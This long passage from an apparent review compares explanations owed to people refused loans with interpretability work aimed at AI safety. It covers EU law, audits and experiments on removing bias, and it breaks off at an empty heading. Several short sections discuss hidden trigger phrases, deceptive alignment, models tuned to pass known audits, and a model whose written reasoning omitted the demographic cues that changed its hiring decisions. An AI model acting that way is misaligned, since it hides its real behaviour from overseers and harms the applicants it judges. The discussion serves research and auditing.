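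Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a component, while causal abstraction tests whether an algorithm describes what the network does. Either framework would give researchers a shared vocabulary, making them less likely to overlook an earlier paper because it used a different name for the same method. But they could still disagree about how much evidence an explanation needs.

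### Is reinvention harmful?

Casper argued that the safety community's habit of renaming and repeating existing work wasted effort, cut researchers off from useful ideas and led too many of them to pursue the same few approaches. One of his supporters argued that if hundreds of people have already worked on a question, somebody who hasn't read their work is unlikely to have a new answer.

Some readers disagreed with Casper. One defended reinvention as valuable, and Casper replied that he knew of no good argument for it and asked to hear one. Another thought "reinventing" was much too strong a word for some of his examples, such as his argument that proposing a mechanism for a network is a lot like program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a specification. The reader found this possible but far from obvious, and even if the two problems are similar, that does not show that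 one field has repeated the other's work.

The ROME paper openly borrowed its method, so "reinventing" is the wrong word for it too. The word fits causal scrubbing better, but only partly. Redwood arrived at several ideas already in print, then used them to show that the standard account of induction heads was incomplete. Sparse autoencoders have a similar history, in which an old idea and method produced results at a scale nobody had tried before. These cases support the view that a new framing can be productive, but they don't show that ignorance of the earlier work helped. Redwood could have read Geiger's papers and still built causal scrubbing, perhaps sooner.

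Casper makes a stronger case that safety-motivated interpretability researchers were isolated than that they wasted time. A widely read guide gave newcomers the wrong source for one of the field's main techniques, which is evidence of isolation, but nobody in the exchange had an estimate of the time lost.

Researchers could get better evidence by building small networks by hand, so that the true mechanism is known, and testing a mix of true and false hypotheses about them with both interchange interventions and causal scrubbing. If both tests rejected the same hypotheses, causal scrubbing would be largely a new name for an old method, but if it detected errors that the older test missed, the reframing would be justified. To measure wasted effort, someone could give a sample of forum posts from 2021 to 2023 to NLP researchers who know the earlier literature and count how many of the main results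 had already been published.

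## What does accountability require of an explanation that safety does not?

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing test whether an explanation matches what a network computes. An explanation could pass both tests and still be useless to an applicant whose loan the network rejected. She wants to know why the lender refused her, whether the refusal was proper and what she can do about it. The lender owes her an answer because the decision affects her. A safety team studying the same network wants to know how it might behave in future, and the team's members need not be affected by its decisions.

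| | Explanation for the applicant | Understanding for a safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The applicant, her advisers, and a court if she complains | Developers, outside evaluators and whoever decides on release |
| Object | One decision | The model's general tendencies, including on inputs nobody has tried |
| Timing | After the decision, while she can still contest it | Before release if possible, and then during use |
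| Who may reject it | The applicant, and then a regulator or court | Other researchers, or whoever decides on release |
| If it is wrong | She contests the wrong point, or makes a change that doesn't help | A dangerous model goes into use, or developers hold back a harmless one |

The applicant may also want the decision justified. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a paper on reason-giving in law, distinguishes explaining a decision, which means identifying the main factors behind it, from justifying it, which also requires showing why it was right and just. A lender could explain exactly how many points it deducts for a late payment without showing that the deduction is fair. A safety team often doesn't need a justification, because it needs to predict what the model will do, whether or not anyone could defend that behavior.

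### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{income in thousands} - 2 \times \text{late payments}$$

and approves anyone who gets at least 12. An applicant with an income of 28,000 and two late payments scores 14 − 4 = 10, so the lender refuses her. With an income of 32,000 she would have scored 16 − 4 = 12. With one late payment fewer she would have scored 14 − 2 = 12. Either change would have been enough without the other.

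Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people which values of which variables led to a model's score, and what other values would have produced a different score if everything else had stayed the same. They called this a *counterfactual explanation*. In their example, a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 would have got it with £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. In their view, none of these aims depends on describing the model's internal logic, which can involve millions of variables.

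A computer can search for the smallest change that would have altered the result. If $x$ is the real application, $x'$ an altered one, $f$ the model and $y'$ the score needed, the search minimises

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x').$$

The first term penalises an altered application that misses the target, and the second penalises one that differs too much from the original. The search raises $\lambda$ until the altered application gets close enough to the target. For the distance $d$, Wachter and colleagues suggest

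$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k},$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much variable $k$ typically varies between people. Dividing by it puts money and late payments on a common scale.

If the MAD is 8,000 for income and 1 for late payments, raising the applicant's income by 4,000 counts as a change of 0.5 and removing a late payment counts as a change of 1, so the search recommends a higher income. At another lender, whose customers' incomes vary less, the MAD for income might be 2,000. The same rise would then count as 2, and the search would recommend one fewer late payment, although the scoring formula and the applicant are the same.

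Counterfactuals can also provide evidence of discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam results. They asked what would have to change for five students to get an average predicted score. For the two black students, the counterfactuals included a change of race as well as a better exam result, which showed that the network was using race. For the three white students, the counterfactuals changed only the exam result, although the network was the same. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged therefore doesn't show that race was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues thought large-scale statistical analysis was usually a better way to find systematic bias.

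### From a counterfactual to recourse

A counterfactual offers recourse only if the applicant can act on it. She can't pay an old bill on time now, so if she learns that one fewer late payment would have got her approved, she may only be able to wait until the record expires. The explanation could still help her contest the decision if the lender had recorded a single late payment twice.

She can try to raise her income, but doing so may have side effects. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that real actions often change several variables together. Suppose the applicant takes a second job to reach 32,000 and, while working both jobs, misses another payment. Her new score is 16 − 6 = 10, the same as before. If the lender had told her only about income, she wouldn't have known that a missed payment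 could cancel the gain.

The advice can also go out of date, because lenders retrain their models as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change. By the time she earns 32,000, it may no longer be enough. Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, which would oblige the lender to approve her if she made the change it described. Models can also respond to a variable in unexpected ways. Barocas and colleagues imagine one that favours people who have been in their jobs for two to four years but not those who have stayed for five or more, so somebody told to stay longer could stay too long.

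A useful recommendation also has to account for how hard each change would be for the person making it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, observes that one applicant may find it easier to save money and another to find a better job. A lender would have to ask the applicant which is easier, and she might discover later that she had guessed wrong. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that nearly all existing methods give reasons that are sufficient in an individual case. In the loan example, a higher income would have been sufficient but not necessary, because one fewer late payment would also have worked.

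### Who chooses the explanation?

Both counterfactuals in the loan example are true, but the lender decides which one to send. Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives the lender a new form of power over the applicant. If the decision also covers interest rates, the lender could explain how she might qualify for an expensive loan and leave out what she would need for a cheaper one.

Older forms of explanation leave the same room for choice. US credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, usually no more than four. They must not leave out a principal reason, but the law doesn't define precisely what makes a reason "principal". Official guidance suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor either with the average for people who just passed or with the average for all applicants. With invented averages, the two methods give different results:

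| Comparison group | Average income | Average late payments | Her shortfall on income | Her shortfall on late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who just passed | 30,000 | 1 | 1 point | 2 points |
| All applicants | 40,000 | 1 | 6 points | 2 points |

Late payments are the main reason in the first comparison, and income is the main reason in the second. The lender could use either comparison and describe its result as the reason for the refusal.

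A true explanation can even leave out the most objectionable part of a decision. Suppose the lender also deducted 2 points from everyone in one district. An applicant there with an income of 28,000 and one late payment would score 14 − 2 − 2 = 10. The lender could truthfully tell her that an income of 32,000 would have been enough, without mentioning that she would have passed if she had lived elsewhere. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about race. A search for the easiest change tends to skip factors a person can't change, though she may need to know about them to contest the decision.

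The obvious remedies have costs. A lender that wanted to give each applicant the most useful explanation would need to know about her health, family and plans, and collecting this information would invade her privacy. It could instead give everyone several counterfactuals to choose from, but this might reveal the model. In the loan example, two are enough. If an applicant knows that the formula is a straight line, and that the changes she was offered only just succeed, she can work out that the lender approves anyone whose income in thousands is at least

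$$24 + 4 \times \text{late payments}.$$

That would be good for applicants, but a lender that regards its formula as a trade secret is unlikely to adopt such a system voluntarily.

### Explanations between opponents

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) generalize this problem in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Post-hoc methods explain a decision after a model has made it. In a cooperative setting, such as a company helping doctors use its diagnostic software, everybody wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial setting, such as a refused loan, the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the lender, so the lender has reason to provide one that is hard to challenge.

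A lender with this motive doesn't need to lie, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Bordt and colleagues identify several choices that affect the explanation:

- **The method:** Four attribution methods gave markedly different accounts of one prediction about a person's income. On a standard dataset of German credit applications, which has 20 variables, a single counterfactual method could produce more than 100 explanations for each person.
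- **The model:** Two models can make nearly the same decisions but produce different explanations. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a model made of decision trees also worked for a simpler statistical model, even though both had made the same decision about the applicant.
- **The comparison data:** Some methods explain a decision by comparing the person with a reference group. In a small artificial example, changing the group moved almost all of the attribution from one variable to another.

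An outside examiner could check whether the explanations fit the model, but only if she could submit test cases to it. Bordt and colleagues argue that once she has this access, she no longer needs the lender's explanations. For example, she can compare the scores of applications that differ only in the district. Even with the complete code and training data, she could not tell which of several reasonable explanations was correct.

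This argument is strongest for detecting discrimination, where tests on many cases reveal more than an explanation of any single case. It is weaker as an objection to recourse. Learning that 32,000 would be enough helps the applicant even if this isn't the uniquely correct explanation, as long as it is true and the lender will stand by it. She also can't run the examiner's tests herself, so giving examiners direct access solves part of the problem but doesn't replace giving her an answer.

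### Rudin's case for simpler models

Rudin's solution is to replace models that need a separate explanation with inherently interpretable ones, whose form people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a points system. The loan formula is an example. If the lender published it, the applicant could check her score, find all the changes that would help and see whether the lender deducted points for her district.

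Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation may also match the model's predictions while using different features. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this did not follow, because COMPAS might instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

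COMPAS also illustrates the practical dangers of complexity. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, so even if staff mistype only 1% of them, more than half the assessments will contain a mistake. Rudin compares it with a model called CORELS, which predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who is:

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

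These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin thinks interpretable models will often match black-box models, because when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. She therefore suggests banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would require companies to report how well interpretable models did.

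One objection is that companies have little reason to develop simple models, because it is hard to sell three rules that anybody can copy. Rudin accepts that this is a serious obstacle and suggests paying developers a lump sum to release such models publicly. Another objection is that people would manipulate a score if they knew the formula. She answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement. In the loan example, borrowers would improve their late-payment figure by paying on time.

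Her evidence is also strongest for data with meaningful columns, such as age or income. She acknowledges that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, though she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into vision models too. The comparison with COMPAS is a poor guide to whether a few rules could replace a language model that reads job applications.

A model can be understandable and still be unfair. Wachter and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which relying mainly on variables that people considered fair made the results slightly more racially biased and less accurate. Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this when the parties have opposing interests. If many models are equally accurate, a lender could still pick the simple one that suits it best, though the applicant could at least see what it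 had picked.

### Legal rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has two main provisions on automated decisions. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what it does with their data. If it makes automated decisions about them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then give her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

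Neither article uses the word "explanation", which appears only in Recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding introduction. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. In 2022 Bordt and colleagues still thought the EU's highest court would have to settle the matter.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on an automated credit check. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after the check, which Dun & Bradstreet Austria carried out. The customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision had been made, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), and the explanation had to enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

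The judgment, as quoted by the German data-protection site datenschutz-notizen, entitles her to an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This partly answers Rudin's worry that an explanation might satisfy the law without being faithful to the model, because a lender could hardly comply by describing a simpler model that used different variables. But the company doesn't have to hand over its algorithm. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

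Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

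Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but covers only high-risk systems, so it is uncertain whether an applicant can rely on it before December 2027. Until then, the GDPR gives her a firmer basis for requesting an explanation.

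### What no applicant would ask for

Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network that gives the same scores in every test. During training, the network also learned to add 20 points to any application containing a certain phrase, which never appears in the test data. Rejected applicants get true explanations about income and late payments, while those who happen to use the phrase get loans and have no reason to complain. Everyone affected could receive a satisfactory explanation without anyone discovering the fault.

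A safety team has to look for faults like this before they harm anyone. Kästner and Crook argue that testing every possible input is often infeasible, and that explanations of individual decisions don't let people predict how a system will behave in new situations. They ask readers to imagine an airport weapon scanner with the same weakness as CLIP, which mistook a labelled apple for a phone, an error that ordinary reliability tests had not predicted. The AI Act also addresses this need, since Article 14 requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to understand its capacities and limitations.

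The problem is worse with *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during training but has different ones. Good test results are then weak evidence, so researchers have a reason to examine the model's internals that is unrelated to any particular decision. However, Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can handle such failures.

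### Could each side use the other's explanations?

A circuit would rarely help the applicant directly. It might show which components of the network combine her income with her payment record, but she would still need to know how much more she has to earn. It could help her lawyer if researchers found a component that represented her district and showed that changing that component altered her score, which would be evidence of how the lender had treated her. An examiner could get similar evidence more easily by changing the district on the application itself, if it was listed there. The circuit would be more useful if the network had inferred the district from other details.

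Anyone with a complete account of the mechanism could calculate every counterfactual. The loan formula is a complete account because it gives the score for any income and payment record. Researchers usually have only partial accounts of large networks, and these may not be enough to calculate the correct score for even one applicant.

Counterfactuals are also useful to the safety team. Wachter and colleagues point out that the same search produces *adversarial perturbations*, small changes to an image that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The team could use it to look for minor edits that turn a refusal into an approval. If the search allowed changes to the text as well as to the numbers, the team might find the phrase worth 20 points. If they found no such phrase, one could still exist. Even if they did find it, the search would not explain how the network recognises the phrase or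 what else triggers the same response.

In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) similarly separate XAI explanations centred on people and values from those that help researchers question a model, for instance to find and fix its faults. They argue that researchers have neglected methods for questioning models and that AI safety needs them. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) had already warned that justifications can focus on single actions and become a means of persuasion.

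But both accountability and safety can involve people who want to justify a decision and people who want to question it. The lender wants to justify its decision, while the applicant wants to question it and needs an explanation that could reveal an error or an unfair rule. Similarly, a company that wants to release a model has reason to describe the model's internals in a reassuring way, just as the lender has reason to choose a convenient counterfactual. An outside evaluator who received only the company's account of a circuit would be in much the same position as the applicant, and would do better to examine the model directly.

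## How separate are the safety and ethics fields, and what has passed between them?

AI ethics and AI safety researchers seldom write papers together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025.

### Counting co-authors

They started with 102,329 papers from general machine learning conferences, NLP conferences and three specialised ones, including FAccT and the AI, Ethics, and Society conference (AIES). They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". Because many matches were irrelevant, they then used a language model to screen titles and abstracts and remove papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords,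 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

*Homophily* is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. In a co-authorship network, where a tie joins two people who have written a paper together, it can be measured as

$$H=\frac{SS+EE}{SS+EE+SE},$$

where $SS$ is the number of ties between two safety researchers, $EE$ the number between two ethics researchers and $SE$ the number between the fields. Roytburg and Miller found that $H$ was 83.1%. Their percentages for each field imply that for every 100 ties between the fields there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, $H$ would have been about 51%.

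Roytburg and Miller checked the result against two null models. In the first, they kept the network but assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. In the second, they kept each person's number of co-authors but randomised who those co-authors were. They ran each model 1,000 times and almost never found as much homophily as in the real network.

Their other headline claim is weaker. The abstract says that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results concern authors. They give the share of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields that pass through the people with the most co-authors:

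| | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

Shuffling the labels hardly changes the figures, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics. A few prolific people connect everyone else, as in many co-authorship networks. The study also calls the connection between the fields fragile. Removing the 200 best-connected authors cut the top 5%'s share from 88.1% to 50.8%, but with shuffled labels it fell about as far, from 86.4% to 47.5%.

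The distance between the fields is also modest. Five or fewer co-authorship steps connect 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs of researchers, compared with 21.5% when field labels are assigned at random, but only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are that close. At seven steps, the gap between the fields is no longer statistically significant.

### Who is missing from the count

The network includes only the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of the papers, and 2,328 of them matched keywords from both lists. The formula for $H$ has no category for these mixed authors, so the count must either leave them out or assign each one to a side. Either way, we learn little from it about the people most likely to connect the fields. Some of them may not connect the fields, though, since a safety researcher who once used the word "transparency" would count as mixed.

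The keywords also make the study a poor guide to interpretability. The safety list includes both "interpretability" and "explainability", so a researcher who designs explanations for rejected loan applicants could count as a safety researcher. The study omits the 2025 proceedings of ICML and NeurIPS, as well as all preprints, journals and forums, which contain much of what safety researchers wrote before 2023. Including the forums would probably make the fields look more separate. But people can read and use each other's work without writing a paper together.

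A search found no comparable count for interpretability alone. The nearest was *From Insights to Actions* (2024), which uses citations to measure the influence of interpretability research within NLP. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain that such counts are difficult because searching for "mechanistic interpretability" brings in papers about mechanisms unrelated to AI. Adding "neural networks" loses relevant papers that don't use the label, so someone would have to sort the papers by hand.

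### Distant risks and present harms

Roytburg and Miller suggest that two arguments underlie the separation. One is the *distraction argument*, made by critics of AI safety such as the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. They argue that talent, money and attention are limited, and that safety researchers devote them to unlikely catastrophes while existing systems harm people, especially those in marginalised groups. In their view, this delays justice for those people until someone has dealt with a speculative danger.

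Safety researchers can reply that the two causes don't compete for the same money. Without AI safety, many of their donors might have given to pandemic prevention rather than to research on hiring bias. They can also argue that some failures are irreversible, so the work has to begin while the danger is still hypothetical. Their reply is good on money but weaker on attention, because a legislature that spends its time on one problem has less for the other.

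In the *scoping argument*, engineers complain that ethics researchers criticise whole social systems and then call for "justice" or "inclusivity", which nobody can write into a training procedure. But a recommendation can be precise without being about the model. In the screening example, "Have someone read every application that scores between 40 and 60" would be a clear instruction that requires no change to the network. Safety researchers are also poorly placed to demand precision, since "aligned with human values" is no easier to formalise than "just".

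The co-authorship data can't show whether either argument keeps researchers apart. Researchers mostly write with their supervisors and colleagues, so separate departments and funders could produce the same pattern even if nobody had heard of the dispute. Roytburg and Miller themselves conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual.

### What auditors need to see

Audits matter to both fields, and one of the main arguments for giving auditors access to a model's internals appeared at FAccT. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, included Marius Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research as well as David Bau and a contributor from Harvard Law School. They distinguish four kinds of access:

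- **Black-box:** the auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor also gets some internal information, such as certain activations.
- **White-box:** the auditor can see all the weights and activations and can train the model further.
- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor can see the training data, documentation and results of the company's own tests.

Their main argument is that a finite number of queries can reveal a fault but can't prove there are none. Someone testing the lender's network from outside would probably never find the phrase that adds 20 points. Developers who know the tests can also adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

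Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. With black-box tests, the auditor can only collect conversations in which it did or didn't. With white-box access, the auditor could train a probe to tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the probe failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics.

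The example requires caution because a probe can miss information that a model contains, as linear probes at first did with the Othello model. A large chatbot would also probably represent a user's politics in some way, whether or not this affected its answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Queries are easy to repeat, work on any type of model and show how the system would really behave. The article leaves open when auditors need more access, so the two positions are closer than they sound. An auditor checking whether a lender treats two districts differently may need only queries, while one looking for a hidden trigger needs more access.

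Companies worry that auditors might leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. At the start of 2024, all publicly known outside audits of the most advanced systems had been black-box.

### Removing a gender shortcut

The two fields have also exchanged data and methods. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested a safety technique on *Bias in Bios*, a collection of professional biographies that researchers presented at the fairness conference in 2019. Yonatan Belinkov, who co-authored the 2020 study of gender bias in GPT-2, also worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

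They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses but gave it only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They then tried to remove its reliance on gender without showing it a single male nurse or female professor:

1. They used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features, and found the 67 features that most affected the classifier's answers.
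2. They looked at the text that activated each feature and judged that 55 had nothing to do with the profession. Some of these, for example, promoted words associated with women.
3. They set those 55 features to zero.
4. In one version, they then trained the classifier again on the original biased data.

They tested the results on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender instead of the profession, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

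| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited and retrained classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Removing neurons worked much worse, even though Marks and colleagues had used the balanced data to choose which ones to remove.

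The researchers had a safety problem in mind. Suppose people train a model by rewarding answers they approve of. If they approve of every good answer and no bad ones, nobody can tell from the training data whether the model has learned to give good answers or to win approval, just as nobody could tell from the biographies whether a model had learned to detect profession or gender. The experiment is an easy version of that problem because the researchers had planted one shortcut in a small model, and a feature that responds to words about women is easy to recognise. A feature for seeking approval might be harder to recognise.

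### Bias in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied a case much like the screening model. They asked language models which candidates to interview, using résumés that differed only in names or other signs of race and gender. They instructed the models in every prompt not to discriminate. In simple tests this worked, and interview rates were nearly equal across groups.

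It stopped working when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2% to 11%. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signals changed, but race and gender never appeared in its explanations.

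Karvonen and Marks therefore changed the activations. For gender, they took the average activations for men and for women, and used the difference to get a direction $\phi$ of length 1. They then replaced the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - (\phi^\top h - b)\,\phi,$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along $\phi$. If men average 2 along this direction and women average 6, then $b$ is 4, and the edit gives every application a reading of 4. They did the same for race, at every layer and every position in the text.

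This reduced the gaps to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%, in all four open models they edited. It also worked when a résumé gave no name but mentioned a historically Black college, although they had found the direction using separate, artificial examples. The loss in general ability varied by model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small lost 0.1 percentage points and the smaller Gemma-3 model lost 3.7.

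The experiments covered two racial groups and two genders, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. The method also addresses only one kind of unfairness. In the toy screening model, only the employment gap lowers the score, so neutralising gender would change nothing and the employer would still reject the applicant who scored 41.

Open Philanthropy, a funder often associated with distant risks, gave a grant for Karvonen's research on discrimination in hiring. This is one counterexample to the distraction argument, but it doesn't show how funding is divided overall.

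### Is bias in one place?

Other researchers have tried to find the components that produce bias and remove them. Dasu (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, reports that switching off selected attention heads cut gender bias by up to 40%. An automated search chose the heads by their predicted effect on fairness and the model's general usefulness. Such a search may improve a model without explaining what the heads do.

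Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, tested a method based on the stronger claim that certain heads carry the bias. The method uses questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and counts an answer as unfair if the model picks a group and fair if it declines. It then scores each head's contribution to the unfair and fair answers, and switches off the heads that score highly only for the unfair ones.

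At first the scores seemed to measure the length of the answer, because unfair answers were usually short. On one model, the scores had a correlation of −0.95 with a map of heads related to length. Alam then varied the instructions to produce long unfair answers and short fair ones. When the prompt asked for a single short sentence, length explained just 1% of the variation in the scores. But the unfair answers to that prompt almost always named a social group and the fair ones almost never did, so the scores could reflect either bias or the mention of a group.

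When Alam switched off the supposed bias heads, neither of the two models became fairer. In one test, unfair answers seemed to fall by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the output was too garbled to classify. Switching off the heads linked to *fair* answers did stop the models from declining to answer, so the experiment could detect an effect. Alam used compressed versions of the models and far fewer questions than the method's designers did, so the result casts serious doubt on the method but doesn't conclusively refute it.

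Even when removing components reduces bias in one context, it may not work in others. Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, asked Llama 3 for advice about people whose names suggested they were Black or white, such as what price to offer in a purchase. The model disadvantaged people with Black-sounding names, the opposite of what Karvonen and Marks found in hiring. Removing neurons brought the average bias close to zero in the context used to choose them. But removing neurons chosen for financial decisions reduced the bias in commercial transactions by only about 40%.

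Karvonen and Marks had much better results in new settings, possibly because they removed the information about race instead of the components that acted on it. A model might represent race in much the same way across tasks but use it differently in each. This can't be the whole explanation, because Nguyen and Tan, whose study they cite, also removed race information from two smaller models. Doing so roughly halved the bias but generalised poorly to new prompts.

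Ma and colleagues found that much of a model's bias depends on the context, so they argue that the law should hold responsible the companies that put a model to a particular use, as well as its developer. If bias were a single general concept inside the model, the developer could remove it once for everybody. For the screening model, the company responsible would be the employer, who knows the job and can test the model on real applications for it.

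## Do interpretability methods beat simple baselines and random networks?

Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the screening model and finds a feature that activates whenever an application mentions a gap in employment. She concludes that the model has learned to recognise gaps. To check this, she could replace all the model's weights with random numbers and train a new SAE on the randomised model. That model has learned nothing about employment, so if the new SAE also contains a gap feature, her original finding is poor evidence of learning. Both features may be responding to the word "gap" in the application.

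She could also search the applications for phrases such as "career break". If that works just as well, the SAE is unnecessary for finding gaps.

Researchers use a *random-network control* to test whether an explanation reflects what a model has learned, and they compare a method with a *simple baseline* to test whether it is worth the extra effort for a particular job. A method can pass the first test and fail the second, since a true explanation may be less useful than a keyword search. Researchers in XAI and NLP were using both tests by 2019, several years before they became common in SAE research.

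### Saliency maps that survive random weights

In 2018 Julius Adebayo, Been Kim and colleagues tested the saliency maps that researchers used to explain image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps each time. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but maps from guided backpropagation, a method people liked for its crisp outlines, hardly changed even after the network could no longer classify anything.

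These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that doesn't use a neural network. A map that outlines a bird may therefore reflect only the edges in the image. Someone who judged the method by how sensible its maps looked would have missed this problem.

### Control tasks for probes

Probes have a similar weakness. Random networks keep a lot of information about their inputs, and a probe can find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, reports a small test on 300 sentences from film reviews. Using the activations of a randomly initialised BERT, a simple probe told positive sentences from negative ones better than chance.

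A powerful probe may also learn the task by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to detect this in 2019. Suppose a probe has to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. For the *control task*, the researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it the same wherever the word appears, so "manager" might always count as a verb. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined

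$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

With invented numbers, two probes might compare like this:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92% | 65% | 27 points |
| Small neural network | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

The neural network is more accurate, but it could have memorised most of its answers. The linear probe's result is better evidence that parts of speech are easy to read from the activations.

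Measuring selectivity as well as accuracy changed some conclusions. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a 2018 language model, and found that probes on its first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second. But the second-layer probes were much more selective, so it was no longer clear which layer represented parts of speech better.

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected in 2020 that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, because a weaker probe underestimates how much information the activations contain. But the activations can't contain more information about a sentence than the sentence itself, so by that standard a network never adds information. Selectivity is more useful for measuring how accessible the information is, though it doesn't show whether the network uses it.

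### Is attention an explanation?

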